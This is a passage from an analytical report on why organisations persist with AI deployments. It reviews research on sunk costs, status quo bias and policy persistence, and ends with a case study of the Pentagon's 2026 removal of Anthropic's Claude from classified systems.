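Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, studied people who take over someone else's failing goal. Students set a target for the number of *a*'s they could circle in a passage in one minute, with a cash reward for reaching it. Those who fell short could divide two more minutes between the old target and a new one with the letter *i*. Other students worked towards a target the experimenters had assigned, and a third group took over from a predecessor who had failed. In 31 groups of three people with identical targets, those who had set the target gave it 71% of the extra time, those who had been assigned it 60%,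 and those who had inherited it 51%. Only the difference between those who had set the target and those who had inherited it was statistically reliable.

The letters students had already circled still counted towards the old target, so those who stayed with it had a head start. The ones who gave it 71% of their time may have made the better choice, even though their persistence looks like escalation. The experiment shows that people who inherit a goal persist less, but it doesn't show who persisted too much.

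Some experiments find no effect of responsibility. Dhanda and colleagues found none in another of their replications, which used 568 people and an imaginary $10 bet on when a bus would arrive. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost bias in a two-stage investment task. Doerflinger and colleagues add that responsibility made no difference in that task either, and suggest that participants knew too little about the costs and chances of success to feel responsible for the first investment. People who approve a new AI system may know just as little about its costs and chances of success.

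### The pull of money already spent

Reviewers may also hold on to a system because of what it cost, even if someone else approved it. Self-justification doesn't explain why they would care about money they didn't spend, but prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, offers a reason. Once a project has lost money, each further loss hurts less than the one before, so a gamble that might recover the money looks attractive. In their third experiment, Doerflinger and colleagues found that players reinvested more when the game presented the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

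Newcomers seem to be influenced by what others have already spent. Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, ran eight experiments with 6,076 people and found sunk cost effects when the money was someone else's. In an example described by Białek and colleagues, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time and money into it. A new director could likewise be more inclined to keep software because her predecessor had invested in it.

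Several research teams have pooled the experiments on these effects. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared the many proposed causes of escalation across the literature. Doerflinger and colleagues report that Sleesman's team found a small effect of preferring the original option, too small to explain the effect of responsibility. The team also found that people who were only told they had made the first decision escalated as much as people who had actually made it. This is puzzling, because if responsibility is what matters, actually making the choice should have a larger effect.

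Wang and Keil (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation*, pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect of sunk costs, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. A large effect is conventionally at least 0.8 standard deviations, about twice the effect of responsibility in Dhanda and colleagues' replication. The difference between project types is plausible because progress on software is hard to see, so a manager may believe for months that a project is nearly done. But the results varied more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any one agency.

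Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, analysed 98 effect sizes and distinguished two types of decision. In a *progress decision*, someone decides whether to spend more money to finish a project, and in a *utilisation decision*, whether to use something already paid for. The benefits agency would face both, because it would have to decide whether to spend more on connecting the tool to its other software and whether to use a licence it had already paid for. Roth and colleagues found clear evidence of a sunk cost effect overall. In utilisation decisions the effect weakened with time, so people who had paid for a basketball ticket long ago were more willing to miss the game. Older adults were less prone to the effect than younger ones. Familiarity with economics didn't reliably protect people, which fits the earlier finding that students who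 had learned about the endowment effect predicted it no better than others.

Most of this research uses hypothetical scenarios, which is a serious weakness. According to Białek and colleagues, Negrini's team found that the same participants showed the usual sunk cost effect in traditional scenarios but the reverse in a real investment task. In a treasure-hunting game that Roth and colleagues describe, players mostly ignored what they had paid to sail to an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more. Researchers also dispute whether spending effort has the same effect as spending money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce a sunk cost effect for mental work, so it would be rash to assume that the hours caseworkers spent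 in training will make them loyal to the tool.

The best evidence from real organisations comes from company takeovers. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* reports that Guenzel studied acquisitions by publicly held companies and found that sunk costs affected how often they later sold the businesses they had bought. "Under standard economic assumptions, we should see no relationship," Guenzel said. A study by Vetter and others, cited by Roth and colleagues, is closer to the agency's case. It found that sunk costs made people more inclined to stick with earlier decisions to outsource IT. Both results give the director reason to expect that the purchase price will influence a review, though neither shows how large the effect would be.

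### When carrying on is the better decision

An organisation may be right to keep funding a disappointing project. The most familiar reason is that a half-finished project costs less to complete than a new one. Suppose the agency has spent $2 million on the sorting tool, needs another $500,000 to connect it to the case-management software, and expects savings of $800,000 from then on. The agency should never have begun, since it will have spent $2.5 million to save $800,000. But it can now spend $500,000 to save $800,000, so it should finish unless another use of the money would gain more than $300,000.

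Many sunk cost experiments don't separate the effect of past spending from the project's remaining costs and expected returns. Roth and colleagues describe a study by Garland in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as more of its budget was spent. That could be a sunk cost effect, but a project that has spent 90% of its budget may also need only the last 10% to finish. PMI's *The critical point* relates a similar objection from Northcraft and Wolf, that researchers usually tell participants what a project has cost but not what it would earn, so a sound decision to keep investing can look like a sunk cost error.

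Early results are also noisy. Imagine that the director begins with 70% confidence that the tool is sound. A sound tool has a bad quarter 40% of the time, perhaps because staff are still learning to use it, while an unsound one has a bad quarter 80% of the time. After one bad quarter, the probability that the tool is sound is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.54

She could reasonably carry on at that point. If each quarter is independent of the last, a second bad quarter should lower her confidence to 37% and a third to 23%. A director who is still 70% confident after three bad quarters is no longer taking the results into account.

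Unclear early results can affect how people respond to later failure. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people allocate money to marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback. Everyone then received bad news, and only those who had started with ambiguous feedback escalated. If nobody can tell whether the sorting tool is working in its first year, the director may find it harder to recognise failure in the second.

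Continuing can also be a way to learn. An agency that stops after three months will never know whether the errors would have fallen once caseworkers had corrected the tool's settings. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay that questions the idea of a sunk cost fallacy, suggests that reluctance to quit may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. It adds that most of the convincing cases of sunk cost bias involve organisations, where causes such as competition are more likely explanations than psychology. But learning justifies another year of using the tool only if the agency will measure something that could change its decision. The argument that the next version will fix the problem is especially tempting with AI, because another version is nearly always on the way.

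Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a model of repeated funding decisions that produced what looked like escalation, even though nobody in it made an error. A project's length and expense are therefore weak evidence that its managers were biased.

### A test for escalation

A reviewer can tell sound persistence from escalation by asking whether the decision depends on anything that it shouldn't. Let *B* be the benefits from today onwards, *C* the costs from today onwards, and *X* the exit cost of withdrawing. The agency should keep the tool if

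*B*(keep) − *C*(keep) > *B*(withdraw) − *C*(withdraw) − *X*

The benefits include whatever the agency would gain by learning more. The formula leaves out money already spent and who approved the tool. If changing either would change the decision while everything in the formula stayed the same, the decision shows escalation. Doerflinger and colleagues tested this by comparing hands that had the same odds but differed in who had made the first payment.

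The director can imagine that a new director arrives tomorrow and finds the tool installed, with the same contract, staff and results, and ask what that person would do. In view of Olivola's findings, the newcomer shouldn't know how much the tool cost. Białek and colleagues mention a similar comparison, in which doctors persist with a failing treatment that they wouldn't start for another patient with identical symptoms. The direct equivalent for the director would be to ask whether she would buy the tool today, but that would understate the case for keeping it, because a new buyer would have to pay for installation, which the agency has already done, and wouldn't face the cost of leaving.

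Bias can still enter through the forecasts. A director who wants to keep the tool may sincerely estimate next year's savings at $800,000 when someone who had no part in the approval, looking at the same data, would say $400,000. Under the formula, her estimate would then justify keeping the tool. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check, although hers may be higher because she knows the system better. If so, she should be able to say what she knows that the other person doesn't.

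### What to expect of a future review

The director can reasonably expect to be slower to give up the tool than someone who had no part in approving it. Staw's experiment, the closest repetition of it and a card game for real money support that expectation, and the experiment on inherited goals is consistent with it. The Polish replication, the bet on the bus and Negrini's investment task are evidence against it. The effect is probably real but modest. Among Dhanda and colleagues' participants who saw bad results, it was 7% of the budget.

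She has much less reason to expect that bad results will make her more committed. In most repetitions of Staw's experiment, people either moved money away from a failing choice or treated it much like a successful one. A review that presents clear evidence of failure can therefore change the mind of the person responsible, even if it changes less than it should.

This evidence comes mainly from people who had been committed to something for a few minutes. A director's bias could be stronger than a student's because she has a reputation to protect. Armstrong and colleagues note that backing a poor project can be rational for a manager whose career depends on avoiding visible mistakes, even when it is bad for her employer. But a director may also share the decision with a committee and a budget office that have less to defend. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan,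 Barton and Duchon found conditional support in a working organisation for giving the later decision to someone other than the first decision-maker.

A modest bias matters most when the results are close. Almost any reviewer would probably withdraw a tool that wrongly delays a third of all claims. But if a tool is only slightly worse than the old procedure, the director who approved it might keep it, while her successor might withdraw it on the same evidence.

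## Judging what happens when nobody decides

The director's bias can affect a review only if one takes place. If her approval has no end date, the agency will keep using the sorting tool unless someone proposes to stop, and nobody will have to judge whether it works.

### Preferring what is already in place

Even when people have to choose, they lean towards the existing arrangement. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) showed this with a questionnaire for 486 students, most in the first year of an MBA. In one question, a highway safety commission had to split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some students picked one of the possible splits. Others read that the commission already used one of them, and chose whether to keep it or switch to another.

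Let *n* be the share of students who pick an option when none of the options is the status quo. Across the questions, the results roughly followed two equations:

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83*n*

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83*n*

If two options would split the students evenly on equal terms, the one already in place therefore gets about 59% and the other about 41%. An option that only 40% would pick on equal terms gets just over half when it is already in place. If a committee at the benefits agency behaved the same way, it could vote to keep a tool that most members wouldn't choose afresh.

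Earlier decisions also influenced students' choices. Students acting as a water commissioner in a drought gave a town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. In another problem, students leased aircraft for a regional airline and could change the fleet in the second year at no cost. Of those who got a good economic forecast in the first year, 87% leased a large fleet, compared with 66% of those who got the good forecast only in the second year, after a bad one. But two of the four versions of this problem showed no clear effect.

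Afterwards, most students readily accepted that the group had shown a bias, but they were slightly sceptical that they would fall for it themselves.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 people. They found the bias in three of the four. It was strongest in the highway budget question, the one most like an official's decision, and weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people can change a colour just by telling the dealer, but may have assumed that changing a budget or a job would involve expense or difficulty the question didn't mention. If so, some of what looks like bias is a sensible guess about what changing would involve.

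Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real choices by Harvard's employees, who could change their health plan every year. Only about 3% did. The rest may have been happy with their plans, so the researchers compared existing enrolees with new ones, who had no plan to keep. In 1986, 9.8% of new enrolees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, while 31.0% of existing enrolees were in it. Older people liked this plan more, but within each age group the longest-standing enrolees were still about two to four times as likely as new ones to have it.

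Most of the alternatives restricted the choice of doctor, so some employees may have stayed with Blue Cross to keep their doctor. Retirement saving is a clearer example. University staff could change how they split future contributions between a bond fund and a share fund at no cost. Participants had been in the scheme for 12 years on average, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever changed the split.

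One group at Harvard did switch plans when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper one with a higher deductible. Within a year, 466 Blue Cross members had moved to it, about 5% of everyone enrolled in any plan. They could keep their doctors and a familiar insurer. The closest equivalent at the benefits agency is replacing the tool with its supplier's newer product. Staff who would never propose a return to manual sorting might happily do this, and the director could mistake these replacements for evidence that the agency is able to withdraw.

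### How large default effects are

Everyone who answered Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire had to tick a box, even to keep the status quo. But studies of defaults also include people who do nothing. They usually compare an opt-out arrangement, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, with an opt-in version of the same arrangement.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 such comparisons covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out arrangements raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. But the results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed clearly higher uptake, ten showed no clear effect and two showed clearly lower uptake. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error.

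Researchers disagree about whether even the average is sound. Studies that find nothing are less likely to reach a journal, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, examined a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They called the evidence for that class undecided.

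Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that this correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Few published effects are negative, so the method treats many negative results as unpublished, which pulls its estimate of the average towards zero. But if most nudges do a little and a few do a lot, there may be no missing negative results. The same method estimates an average effect of 0.26 for the nudges that work in the intended direction. The methodology blog Data Colada argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless, with or without a correction.

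The director therefore has no number to put in her forecast. The 27-point figure comes mostly from individuals choosing for themselves, and the spread around it is so wide that it would be a poor guide even for another pension scheme.

Default effects can also fade. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine American workplace pension plans and found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run. People changed jobs, often before their employer's contributions fully belonged to them, and many took their money out when they left. Some plans raised members' contributions automatically every year unless they objected. Only 40% of those members accepted the first increase, and more opted out later. Leaving a job makes people think about their pension account, and a smaller pay cheque may do the same, so a default that nothing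 interrupts could last much longer.

### Effort, recommendation and loss

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. Each could operate inside an organisation, though in a different form.

Changing an arrangement takes effort. A pension saver has to find a form and work out what to put on it. Choukhmane, an economist who modelled savers' inertia, found that an opt-out cost of around $250 would explain it, whereas earlier studies had needed thousands of dollars. Ending an AI deployment takes far more work than filling in a form. Somebody at the benefits agency would have to write the case for stopping, consult the lawyers and the union, and find people to sort the claims. She would do this on top of her own job, while most of the benefit would go to claimants and colleagues. Effort therefore probably discourages change more in an agency than in a pension plan.

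The comparison of 58 studies doesn't directly support this. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two assistants rate how much each default relied on ease, and the ratings didn't predict the size of the effect. But few of the experiments made opting out hard. Governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but then required a notarised statement instead.

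A default can also look like advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that people who favoured organ donation were more likely to make it the default when they imagined setting the policy, and that other people took such a default as a sign of what the policymaker thought they should do. Jachimowicz and colleagues' data fit this account, since defaults that seemed to be recommendations had larger effects. In an agency, a new manager who finds the sorting tool in use may reasonably infer that somebody competent checked it. That inference weakens as time passes and the software changes, but the manager may not know when the last check was. Staff turnover makes this worse, because it removes the people who remember the doubts at the time of approval.

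The third reason is loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people measure from the default, giving up its advantages feels like a loss, which outweighs equal gains from the alternative. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults had larger effects when people saw them as the status quo, though the evidence was weaker when they allowed for several results coming from the same study. At the agency, withdrawing the tool would create a visible backlog, and a manager's name would be on the decision. The gains might be fewer wrong delays for claimants who never learn that an AI sorted their claims. Xiao and colleagues add that people often regret a bad result more if they acted than if they did nothing, which gives the manager another reason to leave the tool in place.

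Organisations have more time to decide than the people in these experiments did. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that all the factors Jachimowicz and colleagues considered reduced the variation between studies by only 6.7%, so something else must account for most of it. One candidate is how long people have to decide. In the paper's four experiments and four pilot studies, defaults mattered more when people had to decide quickly, and made little or no difference when they had longer. A committee that spends a month on the question might therefore avoid most of the effect.

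But the question has to be on the committee's agenda. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that they always named an alternative in their experiments, while in daily life a decision-maker "may not even recognize the potential for a choice". They expected status quo bias to be even stronger in such cases.

### State policies after close votes

The best evidence on what happens when people stop reconsidering a decision comes from American state referendums. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reports that the Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies put to a close vote since 1900. He wanted to know whether the result of the vote still affected whether the policy was in force decades later.

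Counting how many old policies survive wouldn't answer this, since voters might eventually have adopted a popular policy even if it had lost the original vote. Freitas-Groff used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50%. A measure that won 50.5% of the vote and one that won 49.5% probably had similar support, and rain on polling day could have reversed the results. On average, narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike in everything except the result, so a later difference between the two groups must come from the result. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump at the threshold.

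The jump was still large a century after the vote. Just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, so passing a policy roughly doubled its chance of being in force by then. Many of the policies that had narrowly failed became law in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap closed very slowly.

Some of this catching up comes from supporters trying again after a narrow loss. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method to study local referendums on land conservation. They found that places where a referendum narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, on average, than places where one narrowly passed.

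The pattern of persistence was similar across policy topics and across policies of the left and right. It didn't depend on how important a policy seemed or on its projected budget impact. Obsolete laws that were never repealed don't explain it either. The effect grew when Freitas-Groff excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, because states often repeal such laws. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and referendums abroad showed much the same pattern.

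Close votes may not represent policies with wide support, which would probably pass eventually even if they failed the first time. *How long do policy changes matter?*, Freitas-Groff's summary of the study, describes a simulation he added to a later version of the paper. In it, the effect after a century was about 25% smaller for policies with more than 55% support, but still strong.

Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to fading attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to its ordinary level, and few people care enough to reopen the matter, whichever way the vote went. This account fits the finding that policies persisted less if they drew more news coverage before the election campaign or directly affected more people. He concludes that small numbers of people can set policy by deciding whether to pursue a change, and that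 those who propose policies are "very much in the driver's seat".

His study also contains a rare hint about how well people forecast persistence. Organisations that pay for policy campaigns have to estimate how long a success will matter. According to Freitas-Groff, they typically assumed that a success brought a policy into force about five years earlier or kept it in force about five years longer. His results suggest that the effect lasts more than ten times as long. He thinks many of them knew that five years was an underestimate and chose it to be cautious. Even so, their job was to think about persistence, and an approver usually has less reason to.

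### Attachment and inattention

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support or that people change their minds once a policy is in force. If he is right, a policy can last a century without anyone becoming attached to it. Two well-known theories offer different explanations for why policies last.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies change the politics around them. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had cut social programmes less than they wanted. A programme gives some people benefits worth defending and encourages them to organise, and others plan their lives around it. Cuts impose large losses that these people notice, while most taxpayers don't notice their small gains. Research on this idea has grown rapidly over three decades, and *Policy Feedback*, by Béland et al., surveys it.

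Pensions are his strongest case. Where today's workers pay for today's pensioners, a government that moved to private saving would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and its own. Thatcher was able to cut Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had begun only in 1978 and was not yet paying many people much. America's Social Security was decades older, and Reagan found it much harder to cut. On this account, the cost of leaving a policy grows as the policy ages, even if nobody is biased. A benefits agency that has moved its claims sorters to other jobs would also pay twice if it dropped the tool, since it would keep paying for the tool while it trained new sorters.

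Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) showed that a majority can reject a change that would benefit a majority, even if everyone is rational and nobody is attached to anything. Suppose 100 caseworkers vote on a return to manual sorting. It would save 60 of them two hours a week, because they would no longer correct the tool's mistakes, and cost the other 40 two hours. Forty-five already know that they would gain. The remaining 55 know only that 15 of them would gain and 40 would lose. For each of these 55, the expected change is

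(15 × 2 − 40 × 2) / 55 = −0.9 hours a week

All 55 vote against, and the tool stays. If someone imposed manual sorting for a month, everyone would learn which group they were in, and 60 would vote to keep the manual system.

The model also gives the director some reason for hope, because people learn the effects of a change by living with it, and a majority that turns out to lose from a new tool would vote to remove it. This holds only while they know what the old procedure would be like. Once most of the staff have never sorted a claim by hand, manual sorting becomes the uncertain option, and that uncertainty favors keeping the tool.

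Freitas-Groff's results count against Pierson's account as a general explanation of why policies last. If defenders kept policies in place, one might expect policies that affected more people to persist more, but they persisted less. His evidence doesn't rule out feedback in particular cases, though. A few well-organised beneficiaries can protect a programme without any change in public opinion, and a national pension gives people far more to defend than most ballot measures do. The sorting tool's supplier is also an organised beneficiary, and it will be attentive at renewal time even if nobody at the agency is.

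The length of time that a system stays in use doesn't reveal whether attachment or inattention keeps it there. Let *a* be the chance that someone raises the question of withdrawal in a given year, and *r* the chance that the agency then withdraws. If both stay constant,

chance that the tool is still in use after *t* years = (1 − *ar*)^*t*

At one hypothetical agency, the question of whether to withdraw a tool comes up once every ten years on average, and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5. At another, the question comes up every year, but staff and managers resist withdrawal, so *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.05. At both, the chance of withdrawal is 5% a year, and the tool has a 77% chance of still being in use after five years.

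Suppose that both agencies must decide every year whether to keep the tool, for instance because permission lapses. The chance that the tool survives five years falls to about 3% at the inattentive agency but stays at 77% at the attached one. The 3% figure exaggerates the drop, because without this requirement people raise the question mainly when something has gone wrong, and a routine review would more often end in renewal. Still, the director needs to know whether her agency is inattentive or attached, because requiring a decision remedies inattention but does little about attachment, which requires making the tool easier to stop using or choosing a different reviewer.

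She could find out by checking how often anyone has formally proposed ending a system, and what happened next. Several failed proposals would suggest attachment, while no proposals at all would suggest inattention, although staff may also keep quiet because they expect to lose.

### From state laws to AI systems

An AI deployment should be easier to end than a state law. Repealing a law usually takes a majority of legislators or another public vote, while a manager may be able to end a contract with a letter. Contracts also expire, and budgets are set every year. Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies don't last as long as laws, though he says he is very uncertain. He also saw signs that policies persist less when they can be adjusted by degree, as taxes can. An agency can likewise restrict a sorting tool to simple claims instead of keeping it for every claim or dropping it.

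Yet people may not reverse a decision even when the procedure is easy. A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but Freitas-Groff mentions research showing that presidents repeal these orders even less often than legislators repeal laws. That research doesn't show what would have happened if the first president had never signed, so it can't measure persistence in Freitas-Groff's sense. It does suggest that legal difficulty isn't the main reason old decisions stay in force.

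His measure of persistence may also give a low figure for AI, because it compares places that adopted a policy with places that almost did. If most agencies that narrowly reject a sorting tool this year buy one within three years, this year's decision will soon make little difference to whether an agency has one. Persistence would then be close to zero, even if every agency found its tool very hard to remove. The director needs to know how likely her agency is to withdraw the tool if it disappoints, and the share of disappointing tools still in use would be a better guide to that.

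The attention that AI attracts could work in her favour, because policies that drew more coverage persisted less. A system that decides who waits for benefits may produce news stories, complaints and legislative hearings, but a search function that ranks documents for caseworkers will attract much less interest. Inattention is therefore a bigger risk for the minor systems that an agency approves in large numbers than for a widely debated one.

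AI products also change within months, while the text of a state law can stay the same for a century. Each new version, price change or outage gives the agency a chance to reconsider the tool. But people tend to ask only which version to install or whether another supplier is cheaper. Like the Blue Cross members who moved to the cheaper plan, they can make an active choice without considering the larger one, which here is whether to keep using the tool. Meanwhile, the approval still covers "the claims-sorting system", which after two years may run on a model that nobody at the agency has assessed.

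Before she signs, the director can list the events in the next three years that will make someone look at the tool, such as a contract renewal, a budget round or an audit, and the question people will have to answer at each one. If the questions are only about price and software versions, she should expect the agency to still be using AI to sort claims in three years, whether or not it works well.

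## Estimating what withdrawal takes from real cases

The director can check her forecast against the experience of several organisations that have removed an AI system or undone part of a deployment. In August 2025, OpenAI removed a popular model from ChatGPT and brought it back within days. The same month, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies linked to an AI voice bot, a few weeks after announcing them. In 2026, the US Department of Defense took about seven months to clear an AI model out of its classified systems. At first sight, these cases support the colleague who told her that the agency could always switch the system off, because if a department of that size can remove a model, a benefits agency should be able to stop sorting claims with AI.

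But all three organisations kept using AI for the same work. Their experience shows what it takes to change models or partly withdraw AI, which may be much less than it takes to hand a task back to people.

### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the first frontier model inside the US government's classified networks. It became available there through Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes data software for defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract. Military staff used Claude to search large datasets, summarise intelligence reports and write software.

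The Pentagon's leaders seem to have realised how much they relied on Claude only in January 2026. After a US raid on Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might restrict access, and warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes the leadership's shock at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

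People who approve deployments rarely say in public that they were surprised by how dependent they had become, so Michael's account is valuable. But it is one official's recollection, given on a podcast during a dispute in which that dependence helped his argument. Claude had reached the classified networks in late 2024, under the previous administration, so the leaders who were surprised had inherited part of the decision. Hegseth was already in office, though, when Anthropic announced its contract.

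The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said in mid-February that the Pentagon might end the partnership but would need "an orderly replacement". At least one official therefore expected at the time that removing Claude would take some planning.

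### Eight months of deadlines

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He gave the military six months, until 27 August, to stop using Anthropic's products. The formal designation followed in early March.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline then moved twice. A memo dated 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September. An almost identical memo dated 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September.

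Much of this time was spent passing the order down. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, though it had told some of them earlier. In the letter, it asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove all the products by 1 September.

Even listing where Claude was used was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application relies on it. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, and he expected a flurry of requests for waivers (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

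The March memo allowed such waivers for critical missions with "no viable alternative". According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant them, and a unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. As with the White House budget office's waivers for high-impact AI, the more a unit depended on Claude, the stronger its case for keeping it. The memo also told officials to remove Claude first from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, so the units with the strongest case for a waiver were also under the most pressure to comply.

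Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. A South Korean article based on the BBC's report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), says that the original target was the end of August and that removal took longer because Claude was part of several systems. The department therefore missed its first deadline by about a month but came close to meeting the one it had set in April.

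### Replacing Claude with other AI

Under the definitions used here, this was substitution. OpenAI signed a deal to supply the classified networks almost immediately, and Elon Musk's xAI and Google also expanded their work with the military. On 31 August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that he wanted several. Having several would make another substitution easier, but it would not make withdrawal easier.

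Some of the substitution was as easy as the director's colleague would expect. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI, said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and had no direct connection to weapons. At the benefits agency, it would be closer to a tool that suggests priorities than to one that awards claims by itself.

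The slow part was replacing everything people had built around the model. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and automated workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool. Reuters reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers expected to lose the agents they had made for sifting data. Each replacement also needed security approval, and Joe Saunders, the chief executive of one contractor, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

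If Michael's figure is right, most of the work went much faster than that. He had a stake in reporting success, and a department under orders from the president can hurry its own approvals. Still, Saunders's warning is a reminder that people can also overestimate how hard it is to leave. A director who doubles every estimate because of the research on attachment might keep a bad system that she could have replaced in six months.

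Many of the staff didn't want to give Claude up. Reuters found that some military users were "slow-rolling" its replacement, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the dispute would end before the deadline. A contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". This looks like the attachment that the mug experiments measured, but in a real institution under threat of loss. However, the same people considered Claude the best model available, and nobody can tell from interviews how much of their reluctance came from having used it. According to Michael, Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT by September. If so, some of the attachment lasted only until they had a good substitute.

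Replacing a model can also be risky because its users are used to its particular mistakes. According to Scientific American, operators had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look. They might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Kahn worried that they would be slightly more likely to over-rely on the new model early on.

Reuters also found a small amount of real withdrawal, with some staff going back to querying datasets by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. This was possible for some office tasks, but it would have been much harder in targeting. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in its war with Iran, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. To give up AI altogether, the Pentagon would have had to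 add many more analysts or process far fewer targets. The seven months it spent changing suppliers don't indicate how long giving up AI would have taken.

The case also doesn't show that the Pentagon would drop an AI system that performed badly, since it removed Claude over the terms of use. The order came from the top and threatened careers, unlike most decisions to end a disappointing pilot. The removal may not be final. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely. In March, some officials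 and contractors were already asking whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

### Companies that took people back

In the best-known cases where a company cut jobs because of AI and then hired again, the company kept using the AI, even though rehiring looks more like withdrawal because people return to the work.

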